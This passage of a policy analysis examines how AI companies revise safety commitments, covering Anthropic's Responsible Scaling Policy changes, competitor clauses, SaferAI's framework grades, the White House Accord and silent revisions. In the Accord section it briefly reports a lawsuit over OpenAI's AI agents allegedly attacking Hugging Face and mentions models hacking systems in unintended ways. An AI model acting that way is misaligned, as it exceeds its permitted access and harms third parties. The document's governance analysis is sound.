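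The July revision, version 3.4, changed the research threshold again. Anthropic says it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI tools and the tools kept it at the normal rate. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but Anthropic wants to detect an acceleration that feeds on itself. The same version reduced guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 employees, and it requires the company to disclose each redaction in the public version.

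More changes may follow. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* relays a TechCrunch report from early November that Anthropic was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written by Anthropic's chief executive at the end of that month (Amodei, 2026), describes voluntary steps that the company hoped to "formalize over time", which suggests that they were not yet part of the policy.

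### Anthropic's reasons, one at a time

Anthropic's main argument was that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but said it wanted to prepare for it.

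The argument is strongest for a long pause with careless rivals close behind, and much weaker for a short one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that by November Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without anyone else having to do the same. The argument also assumes that a company needs to be ahead to influence the others. Amodei calls his theory of influence a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. He writes in a footnote that this still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, and he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If both are true, falling behind reduces Anthropic's influence somewhat but also slows the race a little, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

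Any leading developer could say the same thing about its rivals. If they all accept the argument, none of them stops, even if they would all prefer a joint pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, presses this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support one that included all the relevant parties. His answer would show whether he thinks pauses are bad in themselves or only fears less careful rivals, which would be a reason to seek an agreement with them.

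Anthropic also argues that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, although passing didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had arrived by the time such studies finished. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated research, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

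This is good evidence that measurement is difficult, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the duty to stop. Version 2.2 already had a rule for doubtful cases, and by Anthropic's account the company followed it and put the safeguards in place. The ambiguity did make it harder to persuade governments and rivals to act, since "we aren't sure" is a poor argument. The new policy has the same problem. Anthropic admits in its July changelog that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

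METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how difficult it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. METR had extensive access to unpublished data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but still thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. As Zinner reports, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the company hadn't crossed it by then. When a measurement is this close to the threshold, an honest company and reviewer can disagree, so a policy needs to specify what happens while they disagree.

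The third reason is that governments did little. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, "the world would clearly see the dangers" and governments would help with safeguards that no company could build alone. By February 2026, safety had made little progress in Washington. The same post lists the California, New York and European rules among the policy's successes, so governments failed to act mainly at the federal level and on rules that require particular safeguards instead of published plans.

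A visible pause by a leading developer might have been the strongest evidence it could give a government. When Anthropic removed its duty to pause, it also removed the requirement to provide that evidence. Its role in legislation complicates the argument further. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden much state law. Amodei has since written that federal rules should set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas.

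All three reasons rest on a claim that the highest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says that its top security standard, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Yet the strictest recommendation in version 3.0 is for security "roughly in line with" SL4, the level below. A company can also always keep a promise to stop until safeguards exist. The difficulty is that the pause could last indefinitely.

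Anthropic has a fair reply. Version 2.2 left the safeguards for its highest thresholds largely undefined, so the company could have kept the famous sentence and quietly defined them to be easy to meet. It says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Even for readers who dislike version 3.0, it is better than a definition that required little, because they can see what the company gave up. However, Zhu found other changes in the same revision that the company did not mention in its account.

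### Whether people were entitled to rely on the old promise

Anthropic writes that it "always intended" the policy to be a living document, and each version allowed the board to change it. Some people at the company described it in firmer terms. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the first version in a LessWrong post titled "RSPs are pauses done right". A year later, in the changelog for version 2.0, Anthropic said it was loosening several procedures "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A reader in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic might change the details but would keep the duty to stop.

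People rely on such promises when they make decisions. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. If Anthropic loosens its promise to stop, an employee who joined because of it has more reason to complain than an outsider who only approved of it.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the third version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Amodei replied by listing costly choices that Anthropic had made anyway, including a delay to its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the dispute with the Defense Department. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

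The list is decent evidence about the company's character, but it doesn't replace the clause, because outsiders can't use it to predict the company's next choice. Amodei does say, in a parenthesis, that if the company stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". That promise is firmly worded but sets no threshold, test or deadline. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out that it had been wrong.

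### What happens when several companies watch each other

OpenAI had already written a different kind of competitor clause into version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. If a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

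OpenAI's clause is easier to police. Its safeguards stay in place until the company establishes that an exception applies, and it must announce that it is using the exception. Anthropic's appendix requires a delay only once the company establishes that a condition applies, and a reader may never learn that the company considered whether one did.

Other companies have similarly loosened the link between their thresholds and their duties. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that only matches a dangerous one already on the market could pass.

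Each of these clauses is reasonable if only one company has it, but if several do, they can all end up with weaker safeguards. In an invented example, two careful companies score 80 out of 100 for their safeguards and a careless one scores 40. Each careful company's rules let it cut its safeguards to 5 points above a less careful rival's. Both can therefore drop to 45 without breaking a promise, and the least careful company has in effect set the standard for the other two.

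Safeguards can also weaken without a careless company if each careful one underestimates the other by 20 percent. This mistake is plausible because companies keep their security measures secret and a low estimate is convenient. The first company estimates its rival's score of 80 at 64 and, keeping a margin of 5 points, cuts its own safeguards to 69. The second estimates that 69 at about 55 and cuts to 60. The first then cuts to 53. If each company underestimates the other by a fraction *e* and keeps a margin of *m* points, each new score is *m* plus (1 − *e*) times the last one, and the scores settle at *m*/*e*. In this example they settle at 5/0.2, or 25, which is lower than the careless company's score in the first example.

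Accurate information would stop the second decline, because two companies that can see each other's true scores have no excuse to cut. OpenAI's conditions therefore help if it applies them strictly. OpenAI must also announce any cut, which gives rivals a chance to dispute its claim about them. Anthropic has a weaker check, which requires the board and the trust to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' actions.

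Laws could set a minimum standard for all companies, but California's act, for example, lets a company lower its standard and still comply once it has published the new standard and a justification.

Competitor clauses can also raise standards. In the third row of its appendix, Anthropic commits to trying to copy competitors' better safeguards when they are cheap enough. The company reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies have since built filters like its own against biological weapons. But copying works best for safeguards that cost little, and the promise to stop was the most expensive one in the policy.

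### Google's weapons pledge

Google dropped its promise not to build weapons, and measurement difficulties played no visible part in the decision. It had made the promise in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Its AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The promise was narrower than many people remember, because Google said in the same document that it would keep working with the military in other areas.

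On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole list. In a blog post, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of its senior executives, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that supports national security, among other things. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

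There is a respectable case for Google's decision to drop its promise not to build AI weapons. Someone who thinks democracies need good weapons may see no virtue in a leading AI company refusing to help build them, and international law restricts how armies use them. But this argument is about which customers a company should serve. Google cited no finding that AI weapons had become safer, and the old promise was easy to apply, because a company generally knows whether it is building a weapon.

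The Defense Department had also become a more valuable customer. Google was already one of four companies sharing a department cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and that July it was one of four AI developers to win awards from the department. The evidence that Google changed its principles to win this work is circumstantial, but Anthropic's later dispute with the department shows that a company may be harmed by keeping a restriction that a government customer dislikes.

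### Telling learning from retreat

Companies that loosen a commitment say they have learned something, and sometimes they have. Three questions help to judge whether a company's claim is true. Did the company publish a reason that outsiders can check? Does the new text serve the same aim as the old text? Did the change come just before a release or contract that the old text would have blocked?

| Change | Reason published | Same aim | Timing |
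|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests for thresholds every six months instead of three (October 2024) | Yes: the shorter interval led to rushed tests | Yes | After it had missed the old deadline by three days |
| Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard (May 2025) | Yes: few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger | Partly | Eight days before the first release that needed the standard |
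| Anthropic drops the promise to stop (February 2026) | Yes, at length | Partly: disclosure replaces a halt | Mythos followed in April |
| Anthropic narrows its research threshold (July 2026) | Yes: to detect only progress that feeds on itself | Yes, on its own account | When, in METR's view, its models may already have crossed it |
| Google drops its weapons pledge (February 2025) | Yes, but about geopolitics | No | Five months before a new defence award |

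The first question is the least helpful for telling these five cases apart, because all of them have published reasons. It is more useful for judging changes like xAI's removal of its numerical limit on dishonesty, which the company did not explain.

The timing of a change can suggest why a company made it but rarely proves the reason. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out on LessWrong that the 2025 insider exclusion came shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4. To show that the old text would have blocked that release, a critic would need to know whether Anthropic could have stopped a sophisticated insider, and the company has good reasons not to publish that. Mythos is even harder to judge, because under version 2.2 the answer would have depended on whether it crossed a threshold for which Anthropic had never defined safeguards. The timing of the July change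 makes it look worse than it does in hindsight, because four months later Anthropic declared that it had met the narrower threshold too.

An outsider can usually learn the most from the replacement text. The six-month interval looks like learning, because the company still had to run the tests and gained time to run them well. Google's change is a retreat, since the new principles would allow a weapon that the old ones ruled out. Version 3.0 is partly learning and partly retreat. Anthropic learned that ambiguous test results don't persuade governments, and the Risk Reports are a sensible response to that. But none of its reasons required it to completely drop its promise to stop. It could have promised a pause of limited length or a public notice each time it decided to continue.

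Another check requires looking at several revisions together. A company that is really learning should sometimes find that its rules were too loose and tighten them. Anthropic did this with its April change on outside reviewers, but most of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced across the industry loosened them. It is unlikely that so many companies learned from experience, so often, that they had promised too much.

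## Grading the text of a commitment

Zhu's count of loosened clauses shows which way frameworks are changing, but a company that loosens a demanding policy may still have a better one than a rival whose policy was always weak. To compare texts, graders check each one against the same list of things a good commitment should contain.

### How a grading rubric works

A rubric has five parts, and a grader's choices about each can change the result.

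- The criteria are the features the grader looks for, such as a named official who can stop a launch.
- The weights set how much each criterion counts toward the total.
- The scale turns a reading into a mark. A yes-or-no scale is quick, but it gives a passing mention the same mark as a detailed procedure.
- The evidence rule settles which documents count. A grader who accepts blog posts and research papers will find more to reward than one who reads only the formal policy.
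- A second reader checks the marks, because people disagree about whether a vague sentence meets a criterion.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed an early rubric in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. It has seven criteria, each graded from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), and 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete. They didn't grade any companies. They thought governments should ultimately do that, with help from academics and civil society, because companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

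The usual way to combine the marks is a weighted average, which lets a company make up for a terrible mark in one area with good marks elsewhere. In a footnote, Alaga and colleagues suggest that graders might instead multiply the marks for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Suppose a framework scores 80 out of 100 for effectiveness, 80 for assurance and zero for adherence, because nothing in it would make staff follow it. Its average is 53, but its product is zero. Multiplying seems better suited to commitments, since safeguards that nobody applies are worthless. The formula they sketch also gives each category a weight, but those weights can't affect the ranking, because doubling one of them doubles every company's total. A grader who wanted effectiveness to count for more would have to square that mark or raise it to some other power.

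Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI took a more detailed approach, with 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (reducing them with safeguards) and governing the company's decisions. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion, for example, is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each area, either as a number or as a described scenario. Marks run from 0 to 100%, with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90. The steps are closer together at the ends because the graders wanted to separate a company that ignores a topic from one that barely mentions it.

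Narrow criteria make disagreements easier to locate. People who disagree about a checklist can point to the sentence in dispute, whereas people who give a framework a C and a D for robustness may struggle to say where they differ. But narrow criteria also favor long documents. A company can raise its mark by adding a paragraph on a neglected topic, and it rarely loses anything by doing so, even if the procedure it describes is poor. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present and can't tell whether, for instance, a company has set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

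This assessment counts only what companies write in their frameworks, whereas an earlier SaferAI assessment, in 2024, counted every public document. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it. Counting only the frameworks favours companies that describe their practices there over companies that may do more but include less of it in their frameworks.

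One researcher gave the first marks in three of the groups, another gave them for governance, and two more then reviewed everything. Because the reviewers were checking existing marks, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate gradings would have been. But SaferAI also published the quotations and reasoning behind every mark, more than 100,000 words in all, so readers can dispute individual marks.

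Some of the marks are open to dispute. Cohere, which makes AI models for businesses, says in its framework that it leaves out the danger of AI systems copying themselves because the methods for researching that danger aren't mature. Most companies don't explain their exclusions. Cohere still received no more than 10% for justifying its own, but another grader could reasonably have given it 25%, the mark for a topic "partially addressed with limited information".

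### What SaferAI found

The study covers twelve companies, so the graders made 780 separate judgments. The median score was 18%.

| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
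| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

These scores are very low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them. A defender of the companies could say that this penalises a young field for its age, and that nobody yet has good methods for estimating, say, the probability of an AI-assisted epidemic. The graders answer that aviation learned from its accidents, while some AI accidents could be too large or too permanent to learn from, so AI companies need mature practices earlier. Both points seem right.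 A score of 34% is therefore better evidence of how far Anthropic's text is from established practice in other industries than of how careless the company is.

The order at the top also depends on how the four groups are weighted. SaferAI weights them equally, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. If governance counted half as much as each of the other groups, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%. No fact about the companies determines which weighting is correct, so the two are best treated as level.

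SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses. G42 came third, ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The graders may have marked it fairly, but a company advised by its future grader is likely to learn what the grader looks for.

The median is also higher because the study leaves out six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that promised at Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so. It excludes them because there was no text to grade. If each had received a zero, the median would have been about 14% instead of 18%.

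Some of the scores in the table are for texts that companies have since replaced. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, and the company has since published version 3.0 and four further revisions. SaferAI didn't grade Anthropic's separate compliance framework, because the older policy was more comprehensive. Some commitments have since moved to that framework, so the next grader will have to decide whether to count one text or both. Microsoft and xAI also revised their frameworks in 2026.

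The most damaging findings concern risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk a company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. A hypothetical example is a one-in-100,000 chance per year that a model helps someone kill a thousand people. Every company scored below 25% for defining its tolerances, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count. A company is supposed to set a warning level for a model's abilities and a matching level for its safeguards, so that the remaining risk stays within its tolerance. If it never states the tolerance, outsiders can't judge whether the two levels are strict enough, or how much extra danger the company accepts when it relaxes one of them. The difficulty of measuring AI risk only partly excuses this omission, because SaferAI's checklist accepts either a number or a described scenario.

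Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" even for decisions as important as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. Companies also tend to promise that they will develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. The rubric is designed to penalize such language, so the low marks partly reflect the graders' view of what a framework is for. Someone who thinks companies need the flexibility will see the marks as a disagreement about drafting. On some criteria, a company can instead earn marks by letting outside auditors verify what it does.

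Few companies described anyone inside the company who is independent enough to challenge a launch. The median mark for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it. This weakness is harder to excuse than missing risk estimates, because banks and other firms have had risk officers for years and appointing one requires no new science.

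No company scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of danger it isn't already looking for. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming might reveal some, and Nvidia mentions testing for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes a process for finding them.

### The peer ceiling

A company's peer ceiling is the score it would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best provision found at any of its peers. It is an attempt to measure how much the company could improve by using provisions that AI companies have already written, which scores against an aviation-style benchmark do not measure.

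Suppose two companies are graded on three criteria with equal weights.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 75 | 0 | 25 | 33 |
| Company B | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Best mark | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |

Neither company scores above 33, but a company that copied A on the first criterion and B on the second would score 50. SaferAI did the same calculation for the twelve companies it rated, using its own 65 criteria and weights, and found that a company that copied the best performer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

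The gap is widest in governance, where a company that copied every leading practice would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Good governance provisions exist, but most companies haven't adopted them. For analysing risks, a company that copied every leading practice would score only 39%, so its text would still be weak. To improve it further, the company would need to commit to methods that no AI company has yet committed to using.

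The ceiling is probably a little too high. Some of the 780 marks must be too generous and others too harsh, and taking the highest of twelve marks on each criterion tends to select the generous ones. Also, no company has shown that it can carry out all the best provisions at once. A small developer might manage Anthropic's reporting duties or OpenAI's testing but lack the staff for both.

The ceiling also changes when the leading companies change their commitments. If the company with the best clause on a topic deletes it, the ceiling drops, and every other company appears closer to the best available practice without having improved. Graders who want to track progress over several years should therefore keep the old ceiling alongside the new one.

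### Why rankings disagree

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a scorecard called the AI Safety Index. The edition that Stelling and colleagues compare with their own results has 33 indicators in six domains and covers much more than the text of companies' frameworks. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta ahead by one point. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

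The difference comes mainly from what each scorecard counts as evidence. The broader scorecards give credit for safety research and for model cards, the reports companies publish about particular models, but SaferAI ignores both. It rewards Meta for explaining how specific attacks might unfold and for detailed promises to monitor models after release, and it penalises Google DeepMind for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

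A one-point lead is too small to show that Meta has the better framework. The comparison suggests that the two companies have committed to about the same amount, and that Google DeepMind does more than Meta beyond what its framework requires. Someone deciding which company to trust today should probably give more weight to the broader scorecards, but a regulator who wants to know what it could hold each company to will learn more from SaferAI's.

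A high mark for a commitment's text also doesn't show that the developer will keep it. Stelling and colleagues' rubric credits xAI for promising in its framework to share evaluation results, though they note that the company then released its Grok 4 model without a model card.

### Grading the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is short enough to grade in full. It fits on one page, according to the Hindustan Times. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. It opens with a belief that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and adds that this starts with companies that train and deploy frontier models having "robust internal processes and controls". It then sets out four layers:

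1. Internal controls to track what a company's models can do and how they behave, both while it trains them and once they are in use, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The same controls are meant to keep the models from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to ensure that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
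3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee and receive reports from the people running and checking the controls, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

Readers disagree about whether any of this is a promise. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* was written by a former negotiator of security agreements for the US committee that reviews foreign investment. It points out that the words "we believe each company should implement" introduce the layers, and says any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nothing could prove them false. Some coverage made the wording sound much firmer. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, for example, reports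 that the document "mandates" the four layers.

The critic is right about that sentence, but the Accord has a stronger one near the end. After repeating that the controls and audits are critical, the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "Commit to" is on the top rung of Zhu's ladder of verbs, so a signatory that refused to hire an auditor would be breaking its word. The Accord's more serious weakness is that it specifies little about what the companies have committed to.

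The table below uses six of the eight elements that an outsider needs to check a clause.

| Layer | Actor | Act | Standard | Deadline | Publication | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Each company | Monitor models and prevent unintended hacking | Vague: "robust" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Checking team | A team inside the company | Check the controls | Vague: "as intended" | Absent | Absent | Vague: fix any issues |
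| Outside auditor | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | Assess the controls | Vague: "as intended" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Board committee | Independent directors | Oversee the work and receive reports | Absent | Absent | Absent | Vague: fix any issues |

Of the 24 entries, 8 are stated, 5 are vague and 11 are absent. With one point for a stated element and half a point for a vague one, the Accord scores 44%. This score makes the Accord look better than it is, since any text that says who should do what gets a third of the marks. If the grader instead multiplies the six marks in each row, as Alaga and colleagues suggest doing with categories in a footnote, every layer scores zero because none has a deadline or a duty to publish.

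The first layer is weaker than it looks. "Areas like" introduces examples, so a company could leave out chemical threats and still claim to have followed the text. The clause on hacking requires companies to have controls intended to prevent it, but not to guarantee that it won't happen. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports that, on the day of the signing, a legal non-profit sued OpenAI over an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a similar attack happened again, the company responsible could say that it had robust controls and that they had failed.

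The second and third layers both rely on the phrase "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs a monitoring system that examines one conversation in a thousand. An auditor who confirms that rate could report that the system works as intended, though it would miss almost every dangerous request. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* confirms that the Accord sets no technical standards for what auditors must test. The legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall complained more broadly to the BBC that the Accord lets companies define safety on their own terms.

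Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is much more favourable and calls the companies' responsibilities "explicit and clear". This is fair for the first two columns of the table but not for the other four. The institute, a free-market think tank, also likes that companies can choose their own auditors without government licensing, because rigid rules might soon be out of date. However, this lets a company choose a lenient auditor. New laws in California may reduce this risk by creating a process for validating AI auditors, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes.

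The Accord probably adds more for some companies than for others. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* concludes that it doesn't appear to go much further than developers' earlier promises, citing recent statements by Anthropic and OpenAI that they would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". SaferAI's governance marks suggest that the Accord adds more for some other signatories. Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, but Meta scored only 15% and Google DeepMind 12%. An internal checking team and a board committee could add substantially to Meta's and Google DeepMind's published promises, although SaferAI graded only their frameworks and they may already have such bodies.

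The third and fourth layers are the easiest to check, even with so much missing, because a company either has an outside auditor and a board committee or it doesn't. They are also the most likely to support a case by the Federal Trade Commission, which the Cato Institute mentions as a possible enforcer, because a claim to have hired an auditor would be far easier to disprove than a claim to have "robust" controls. The companies later agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, which fills one of the gaps in the deadline column, but that agreement isn't part of the Accord.

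The Accord includes no duty to publish. This is a step back from 2023, when the White House commitments included public reports on significant new models. Under the Accord, the auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the public may never see them. President Trump also signed the document, but it gives the government no duties, and no federal agency has the job of supervising the companies or receiving their reports.

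The companies say they "will" do only one thing, which is to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Center for AI Safety thinks this could be the most important part of the document, because Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss slowing down together. The document has no legal force, so it is unlikely to work as a waiver, at least against private plaintiffs, some of whom have already sued the companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. The meetings could still help fill the emptiest columns of the table. If the companies agreed on a minimum standard for monitoring and published it, auditors could test a company's controls against that standard as well as the company's own intentions.

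## Tracking changes between versions

A grade applies to one version of a text, and a company can publish a weaker version the day after it earns a good grade. An auditor who reads only the current text can't see what the company used to promise, so they would check its conduct against the weaker version and might find nothing wrong. Companies usually publish some account of what they changed, such as a changelog or a blog post, but readers have to compare the two versions themselves to see what that account omits.

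### Saving every version

The first step is to save each version with its date and a hash, a short string of characters that standard software computes from a file. Changing even one comma changes the hash, so two people can compare hashes to confirm they have the same document, and anyone who downloads a file twice can tell whether the company has replaced it.

Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version number. Most of the edits corrected typing errors or links, but Meta made two material changes this way. It published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025 and had changed the text by 28 March without changing the number, so a citation of version 1.1 could refer to either text. Meta deleted the words "match or" from the scope statement, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable ones. It also reworded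 the condition for withholding a model.

Some organisations collect versions continuously. Open Terms Archive has recorded the terms of generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. The AI Policy Watchtower, run by the watchdog nonprofit The Midas Project, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

In early 2025 The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed several of its 2023 White House commitments from its website. Anthropic appeared to have given no notice, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour them. A company may still stand by a promise it has deleted from a web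 page, but readers couldn't tell whether Anthropic did until someone noticed the deletion and the company responded.

### Matching the commitments

For each commitment in the old version, the tracker next looks for the passage in the new version that covers the same subject, wherever it appears. The tracker then looks for commitments that appear only in the new version. Zhu uses six marks, shown here with an invented promise: "We will test every new model for 20 days before release."

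| Mark | What the new version contains |
|---|---|
| Kept | "Before release, we test every new model for 20 days" |
| Strengthened | "We will test every new model for 30 days before release" |
| Weakened | "We aim to test every new model for 20 days before release" |
| Removed | Nothing about testing before release |
| Moved | Nothing, but the promise survives in a companion document or a list of recommendations |
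| Added | A further promise, to publish the test results |

A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, threshold, actor, obligation strength, disclosure or consequence. Renumbering a commitment, or rewording it with equal force, is not material. Some edits strengthen a commitment in one respect and weaken it in another, such as a change to "We aim to test every new model for 30 days". Zhu marks these as weakened.

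Finally, the tracker classifies each change by what a reader would have learned from the company's own account alone. A change is announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Any other change is silent. A post that an employee writes in a personal capacity doesn't count as the company's account.

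### Two edits up close

In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed its threshold for automated AI research in three ways. It dropped the 2020-2024 baseline. It also removed "2x" from the old wording, which described progress as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)". Finally, the old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so.

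Without "2x", readers can't tell how much acceleration counts as substantial. Removing "can" may matter most, because a model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody had yet used to do so, would have met the old definition and doesn't meet the new one. The company could defend dropping "2x" by saying it was only an example, since Zhu's own rules treat examples as illustrations, but removing "can" and the dates changed the rule itself.

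Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu marks the change as partly announced, which seems generous, since a reader would expect a sharpened definition to be more exact.

The second edit concerns outside testing at xAI. Stelling and colleagues compared the company's draft framework of February 2025 with the version it published that August. The draft committed xAI to having external red teams test its safeguards. In August the company wrote only that it "may" give "vetted and qualified external red teams or appropriate government agencies" unredacted copies of its publications. Sharing documents is a much weaker commitment than allowing outside tests, and xAI did not promise even that. The draft also committed xAI to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, whereas the August text says "we may notify" them.

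Stelling and colleagues conclude that xAI no longer commits to external testing of safeguards, and they lowered its marks on three criteria about outside checks. Zhu matches the old promise to a different sentence in the new text and classifies it as weakened, because the change concerns who does the testing. Careful readers can thus disagree about whether a company removed a promise or weakened it, though in this case they agree that xAI now promises less.

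Stelling and colleagues also caution that a change in the text may not reflect a change in practice. xAI may have kept hiring outside testers after August. But it published no account of the revision, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had changed its plans or only its wording.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from twelve developers, including the nine replaced files, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The collection ends in July 2026. Five of the developers had published only one version by then, so the pairs come from the other seven.

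The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company's own account doesn't identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Companies published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contain 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The rate of unannounced changes is 64 percent (252/392) on the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and 30 percent (118/392) on the lenient measure, which does not.

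| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
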